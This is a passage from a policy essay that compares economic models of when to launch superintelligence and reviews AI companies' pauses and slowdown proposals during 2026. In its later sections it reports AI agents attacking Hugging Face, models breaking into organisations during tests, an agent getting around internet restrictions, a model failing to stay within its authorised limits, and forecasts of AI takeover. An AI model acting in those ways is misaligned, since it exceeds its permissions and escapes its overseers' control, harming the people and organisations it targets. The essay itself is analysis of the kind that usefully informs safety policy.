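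Häggström's harshest charge is that the paper makes bold claims and then retreats to modest ones. He says it encourages readers to rush ahead, but Bostrom can answer any critic by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström is especially worried that powerful people will take the results literally.

The charge is partly fair, because the surgery comparison and the line about the harbour sound like general advice, and readers will remember them better than the qualifications. But Bostrom does include qualifications in the paper, where he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He told critics online that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth studying as part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant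 generations.

In a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom adds that the best date also depends on important factors he does not cover. He had planned to study the choice from an impersonal view too, but put that off because the paper was already too long. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could change which date is best. In the worked example, waiting 15 years instead of 9.5 cuts the risk of extinction from 19 to 11 percent and shortens existing people's life expectancy by less than 4 percent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

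## What changes when future generations count?

In the medical case for an early start, only people alive today count. On the impersonal view, people who may exist later count too. There could be far more of them than there are people now, and none of them would live if humanity went extinct first.

### One percentage point or ten million years

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

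Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically delay technology by more than a few decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, extinction loses all of it and a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

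Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. He thought someone who counts only existing people would have to balance the two, as he does in his 2026 models.

His conclusion holds only if creating happy people is good and a life in the distant future matters about as much as one today. He says some discounting of the future would not change the result, but an ordinary economic rate would. At 3 percent a year, a four-month delay loses 1 percent of the future's value. Such rates make sense for comparing investments, but it is hard to see why someone's life should matter less because it starts later.

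The ten-million-year figure also depends on the assumption that humanity would be safe once it got through the present danger. If a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction continued indefinitely, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and lowering the present risk by one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay.

### What waiting costs humanity

Delay also gives other dangers more time to destroy humanity. Binder's timing model compares this background risk with the risk from the transition to superintelligence, and assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence ends the background risk.

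Let λ be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, p₀ the transition risk today and r the rate at which it falls. If the launch comes after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

e^(−λt) · (1 − p₀·e^(−rt))

For a transition risk of p, waiting another year cuts the risk by about r·p. It also costs about λ·(1 − p), which is the chance that something else destroys a humanity that would have survived the launch. At the best moment to launch, the two are equal:

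r·p = λ·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p* = λ/(λ + r)

Suppose transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year, and the yearly risk from other causes is 0.1 percent. Then p* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, and transition risk takes 10 · ln(0.5/0.0099), or about 39 years, to fall to that level.

| Years until launch | Transition risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
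|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 9.5 | 19% | 99% | 80% |
| 20 | 7% | 98% | 91% |
| 39 | 1% | 96% | 95% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90% | 90% |

With the same transition risk, Bostrom's basic model for people alive today gave a launch after 9.5 years at a risk of 19 percent. Nearly all the difference from the 39-year wait comes from the background rate. In his model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, but humanity continues because new people are born. Putting 2.5 percent into Binder's formula gives a launch after about 9 years at a risk of 20 percent, close to Bostrom's result. The 39-year wait is best for humanity, but at Bostrom's death rate more than 60 percent of the people alive today would die before it ended.

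The best time to launch depends heavily on the background risk, which nobody knows. If it is 1 percent a year, the best launch comes after 17 years, when the transition risk is 9 percent. If it is 0.01 percent a year, the best wait is 62 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. If that were the only risk, the best wait would be at least 107 years. The case for launching sooner therefore depends on human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and on superintelligence being able to end them.

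In Binder's model, never launching is always a mistake if the background risk stays above some fixed level, because humanity would eventually go extinct even without a launch. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence could make the world safe. The model also treats all successful futures as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction.

A government that cared only about its own survival, and thought it had a 1 percent chance of destruction each year, would accept a transition risk of 9 percent, even though the best level for humanity is 1 percent. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could in that case increase the danger, by making the launch safe enough for the government but not for everyone else. Publishing it would increase the danger only if the government would otherwise have waited longer, since it would launch anyway once the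 risk fell to 9 percent.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Only survival counts in Binder's model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking to make people richer. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare, including that of future generations, but discounts the future.

In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones made up both figures for illustration. If g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, the planner should keep using AI as long as

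δ · v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The expected loss from the first year of AI is therefore 1 percent of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, and the gain is 0.10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the planner stops when v reaches 10.

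How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is set to 1. An average American life today scores 6, and no increase in consumption could raise the score above 7.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
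|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss from the first year is 0.12 while the gain is still 0.10, so the planner should never start.

Jones's second model has a single, one-off risk when people adopt AI, and it allows AI to reduce deaths from other causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10 percent, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. This table shows the highest risk worth taking:

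| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. Rich people gain little from more consumption, but a year of life gained is worth as much as a year lost to catastrophe. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year and loses another 1 percent to deaths, or 2 percent in total. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5 percent and makes a steady stream of future welfare worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25 percent risk of catastrophe.

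In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk a planner accepts, depending on whether AI also reduces deaths. If AI brings only wealth, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, with infinite consumption and γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. In the 91 percent case, the combined rate of discounting and deaths is 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future is worth about 11 times as much with AI.

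Part of this result comes from holding the birth rate constant, because fewer deaths then mean permanently faster population growth. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births instead, and doubling everyone's lifespan would then justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

These figures seem to contradict Binder's because Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or never. If the same medical benefits would still be available in 39 years at a much lower risk, someone who cares about all future generations has a strong reason to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. Houlden's (2024) extension, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of a pause. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is best in some cases.

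Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, because if 10 percent die, the survivors can rebuild and have children. He acknowledges that this difference could justify more caution.

### Getting through a dangerous period

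In Jones's models, going without AI carries no risk of extinction. But Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also argued for an American lead in superintelligence, think that humanity may already be in danger from the technology it has. They suggest that we may be living through a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

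State risk is the danger of living at a given level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction before it develops the means to be safe. If the stage lasts 200 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. If technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 100 years and the total risk is under 10 percent.

Faster progress can raise near-term risk by bringing dangerous inventions forward, but in this model it cannot raise the total risk. If humanity never reaches safety, extinction is certain at any speed of progress. Stopping is the worst choice, because humanity would then face the current risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that returning technology to its 1924 level would not help either, because people would largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century.

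They argue that safety might eventually come for economic reasons. People in a poor society gain a lot from extra consumption, so they adopt risky technologies. Once they are rich, more consumption adds little to their welfare and they have a valuable future to protect, so they spend more on safety. Under the best policy, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner, and the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to be more careful now.

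In this model, humanity can survive in the long term only if γ is above 1 and safety spending can reduce risk faster than new technology adds to it. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied risk to consumption. Thorstad objected that technology plausibly drives the most worrying dangers, as the *Summary* of his paper on existential risk explains. The 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, and its authors believe this answers the objection.

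In their illustrative simulation, the risk of extinction is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the risks people attribute to AI. If the jump also raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by slightly over one percentage point, humanity would be better off without the jump.

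### When faster progress adds to the danger

The argument is weaker if governments respond badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of how technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total danger over all time is 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and extinction is certain.

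This counterexample resembles the critics' worry about an early start. Agreeing on laws and treaties may take just as long when AI develops twice as fast. According to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that an early draft treated policy as if all of humanity chose it together to maximise welfare. Developers racing each other are not doing that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could be safer if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough.

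Their main result also concerns progress in all technologies at once, whereas an early start on AI speeds up one in particular. They note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may be much safer than speeding up or slowing down everything. AI might accelerate the development of both vaccines and these tools.

The greatest difficulty for applying the result to AI is that developing a technology can itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "transition risk" for any danger of this kind, including the launch of a superintelligence. They make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Without any change in safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the total transition risk by

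2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so faster development doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts it by about 30 percent. Better safety policy can make faster development less risky, but how much it helps depends partly on whether one precaution can protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do this, unlike safety equipment in a single laboratory.

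If safety research takes time that money cannot easily replace, ζ is probably above 1 for AI, because developers who hurry do less of that research before each new step.

When state risk and transition risk are both present, the safest pace is somewhere between stagnation and very rapid growth. Suppose that at today's pace, state risk totals 10 percentage points over the dangerous period and transition risk totals 2.5, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the pace makes each about 5 points, which cuts the total from 12.5 to 10. Doubling it again makes state risk 2.5 points and transition risk 10, which brings the total back to 12.5. If the two starting figures were swapped, halving today's pace would be safest.

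In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is usually positive and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that AI should develop faster than it does now, because the present pace may already exceed the safest one.

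### Learning before adopting

In the models so far, the planner knows how dangerous the technology is. If the planner can learn more before committing, waiting has value even if the technology gets no safer. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman study this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). According to Jones's summary, they find that delay can be best for a technology with large benefits and large costs if some of those costs are irreversible.

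Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 this year but has a 3 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, people who adopt it now will be unable to abandon it, and it will do them damage worth 10 next year and every year after that. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this damage is worth 200 today, so the expected loss is 6. A year of study would reveal whether the technology is harmful, but people who waited for the answer would give up benefits of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 6, so they should adopt it now.

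Suppose the technology has greater growth potential, so that its benefits and any damage grow by 3 percent a year. The damage is then worth 10/(0.05 − 0.03), or 500, and the expected loss is 15. Waiting still gives up only this year's benefit of 10, which makes it the better choice. Greater growth potential can therefore justify slower adoption when a more powerful technology can do more harm. In Jones's simple model, by contrast, faster growth makes AI more attractive because the yearly risk stays the same.

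The value of waiting depends on what people can learn before the irreversible step. In the example, if a year of study had a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger, and people adopted the technology whenever the study found nothing, waiting would save 7.5, which is again less than the delay would lose. People could learn more from trials in places where mistakes are reversible than from an idle pause, and they would enjoy some of the benefits in the meantime. But such trials may not be informative enough for superintelligence.

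### Models and verdicts

The models disagree mostly about what delay costs and whether it makes the technology safer.

| Model | Main assumptions | Verdict on an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, for people alive today | People die at 2.5% a year while they wait; success brings very long lives | Often worthwhile, even at a substantial risk |
| Bostrom, for all future people | The future could last billions of years and counts in full | A mistake if waiting makes extinction even slightly less likely |
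| Binder | 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other causes; transition risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | A mistake; wait about 39 years |
| Jones, with γ at 2 or 3 | Adopt AI now or never, at a known one-off risk | Worthwhile below a risk of 2–7%, or 27–30% if AI halves the death rate |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Danger depends on the level of technology; policy is optimal | Supports faster progress across all technologies |
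| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, transition risk | Developing new technology is itself dangerous | Depends on how much hurrying adds to the danger of each step |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Harm is uncertain and partly irreversible; people can learn about it first | Delay can be best |

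## Could developers slow down in time if an early start proved dangerous?

Most of the safety arguments for an early start depend on a later slowdown. In 2023, Altman argued for short timelines on the assumption that developers would slow down together at critical moments. Learning from near-human systems helps only if people can hold back the next system until they have acted on what they learned. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause fails if nobody pauses, and a lead over rivals makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The medical argument depends least on a slowdown, since someone who would accept today's risk wants the launch as soon as possible.

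A company that starts early will find it harder to slow down later than it was to speed up. Slowing down means giving up some of the revenue and investors that speeding up brought in, possibly when rivals are closest.

### How much warning would there be?

If AI becomes dangerous at a known level of some growing quantity, the warning time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

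W = T · log₂(H/h)

Here T is the doubling time, h is the time horizon of today's best model, and H is the horizon at which the danger begins. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 gives an h of 16 hours. If AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person a working month, H is about 167 hours. H/h is then 10.4, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach H.

| Doubling time | Time from 16-hour to one-month tasks | Time left in December 2026 | Doublings in 39 months |
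|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 15 months | 5.6 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 4.5 months | 9.8 |
| 89 days | 10 months | 1 month | 13.5 |

The last column uses the 39 months it took to make the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows about 900-fold in that time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in Tolkien's novels.

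Passing a law is slow, but legislators can do it in advance. If a law already lets a regulator stop training once a model reaches a set threshold, the response to a warning might take weeks instead of years. However, legislators would have to pass that law before the danger is obvious.

The table assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 20 percent shorter than the one before, 3.4 doublings take 10.5 months instead of 13.5. Ten doublings take 18 months instead of 40, so acceleration matters most to people who think they have years to prepare.

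Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do a month's programming may be harmless if it reliably follows instructions, while one limited to much shorter tasks might hide its own misconduct or help someone build a weapon. The one-month threshold is only an illustration. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, or whether AI has already passed it for some kinds of harm.

People can also miss a warning, as OpenAI did for about eight weeks with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If noticing a problem takes two months and agreeing on a response takes six, a warning time of 13.5 months leaves 5.5 months for safety work. Some forecasters think there is less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano predicted in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

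### Pledges and pauses before November 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several developers' commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Since leads at the frontier have usually lasted weeks or months, a pledge that depends on a significant lead may rarely apply.

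In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. By November 2025, OpenAI was more open to slowing down. According to Rediff (2025), the company said that safety research should inform global decisions, such as whether to slow development to study self-improving systems.

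In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gathered 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world did not yet have them. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

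The first large pauses came in August, after the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

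In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that developers must slow how fast they improve AI. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also endorsed slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026).

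Later that month, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

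President Trump refused to slow AI down, vowing on 29 September never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for several weeks and survive, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop for a year. If each doubling takes 4 months, two weeks is only about a ninth of one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. By late November it had released Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in a weekly round-up. The pauses in training also came after models had misbehaved, so they are little evidence that companies would stop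 before an accident.

### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's next pause delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Announcing the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. He said that, unlike the earlier pause, this one was not prompted by an incident.

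Anthropic used its six-week pause in pretraining to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were due to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that the reassignments made the announcement more than a simple delay. That seems right, because they could slow capability research and speed up safety research after the pause ends. But Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the lost time.

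Amodei still opposes stopping AI development. He thinks a full pause is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He prefers a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers, pushing rivals to copy them. This works best if the company leads, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off, since he finds even Anthropic's standards inadequate and thinks a company can set an example from second place.

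The essay also outlines a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees.
- After training a much more powerful model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait would start at about 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it.
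- A regulator would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it delays each new model's work on its successor.

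A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed different limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that there should be a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing.

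Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and said it was not a natural position for him to be excited about, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is far from his position in 2023, when he and his colleagues doubted that anyone could safely stop superintelligence.

### How much time would the proposals buy?

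A waiting period after each new frontier model would delay superintelligence by less than one might expect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this policy in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

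For example, suppose better AI tools double the speed of research every eight months. A team that always uses tools two months out of date then works at 2^(−2/8), or 84 percent, of full speed, so a year's research takes a little over 14 months. With tools 14 days out of date, the same research takes about 15 extra days. The delay grows over time because slower research also delays better tools.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's model, the waiting periods he now proposes would add less time than that. Four months is about one doubling at the recent pace, and the six-week delay to pretraining is about a third of one.

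Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of Claude had to follow once recursive self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

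The threshold rule could provide much more time, because it would hold a model back until the developer could show that it was safe. The delay might last a week or ten years, depending on how much evidence the regulator demanded. This rule is the most powerful part of the plan, and critics who judge the plan only by its 14-day wait overlook it. But it is also the least specific part and exists only as a proposal.

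In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the world needs many years because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

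Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. A few months of concentrated work could help a great deal if the remaining problems are mostly weak security, careless testing and badly designed training, but it will make little difference if nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than people.

### Who would enforce a slowdown?

Each company now mostly decides for itself when to slow down and when to resume. Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but it sets the criteria itself. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position has a reason to keep its pauses short even if it takes the danger seriously.

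Amodei wants a federal law because voluntary measures will not bind everyone. He thinks states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. OpenAI is vaguer in its statement and does not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

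Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Trump's opposition to slowing AI makes either kind of law harder to pass, but his opposition might matter less after a serious accident.

Until there is a law, companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. But antitrust rules generally forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that. It might also help the companies keep prices high. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to help arrange talks between the companies and, if necessary, grant narrow exemptions for cooperation on safety. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait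 for an exemption before it addresses AI safety. He is right about OpenAI's own precautions, but a joint limit on the pace of development is legally riskier.

### Could outsiders check?

An agreement to slow down is of little use if companies can break it unnoticed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. The company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. False statements in a share prospectus carry legal risks, so the disclosure is decent evidence that the delay was real. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay well before presenting it to the public as a step towards pacing AI.

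Embedded evaluators could help, because they could see training schedules and talk to staff. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. But evaluators also have to be free to publish their evidence, and METR mostly could not do so in its November report on Anthropic. The 14-day rule would be especially hard to police, since many experiments serve both safety and capability research, and Anthropic would normally decide which purpose counted.

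OpenAI proposes to base capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. A developer can measure perplexity before teaching a model to use tools or carry out long tasks, so a limit could apply while the model is still relatively easy to contain. Regulators also wouldn't have to guess which dangerous ability will appear first.

But a perplexity limit alone would be easy to get around. Since different developers' scores are not comparable, a regulator would need a common test that no company had trained on. A company could also keep its base model just short of the threshold, then make it far more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. And OpenAI says the limit should ultimately compare models with people, which a perplexity score does not do.

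OpenAI's first condition, that people can monitor the model, relates more directly to the danger. But OpenAI has not said how much monitoring would be enough. A strict requirement might stop development soon, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor than that of earlier models, while a lenient one might allow almost anything.

### Would China overtake a slower United States?

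Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A long American pause would therefore seem to give China the lead, and supporters of an early start often treat this as a decisive objection to slowing down.

But Chinese developers would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already succeeded and learn from published research, so they would have less help if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

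How much of its lead over China the United States would lose depends on what it slowed. If companies finished new models but held them back from release, Chinese developers would have fewer outputs to copy, and the real gap might stay the same or grow. If companies instead had less computing power for research, they would lose some of their lead, though the loss might be modest because each advance takes several times as much computing power as the last. For example, if each step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power loses only about 0.3 of a step.

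ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead. This is compatible with Lifland's view that a slowdown of many years would require China's agreement. A lead of around half a year might survive a few months of restraint, but probably not a decade of it.

Amodei's September essay described several possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before models are released would be harder, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties limited the number of missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack. But software that speeds up AI research is much easier to hide than missiles,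 which inspectors could count. So far the US and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit anyone's research.

### Would a pause protect today's leaders?

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this accusation in 2025, and critics repeated it in October 2026 after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

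Some of Amodei's proposals could favour large companies. Audits, embedded evaluators and risk reports cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little, but could be a heavy burden for a small one. Capability thresholds, by contrast, stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. The law could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the expensive duties only to developers near the frontier.

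Anthropic's delay does not seem to have worried its investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches warns against reading too much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. It also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the company still had new products to sell.

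The last objection is that a pause builds up a compute overhang and makes later growth faster. The seriousness of this problem depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. If a company's computing power grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's recently has, it has about 17 percent more after six weeks but 16 times as much after two years. Six weeks of new chips would not cause much of a jump, especially if customers and smaller experiments used them in the meantime. A pause of several years could cause a large one unless governments also limited the supply of chips or how quickly developers could start using them after the pause.
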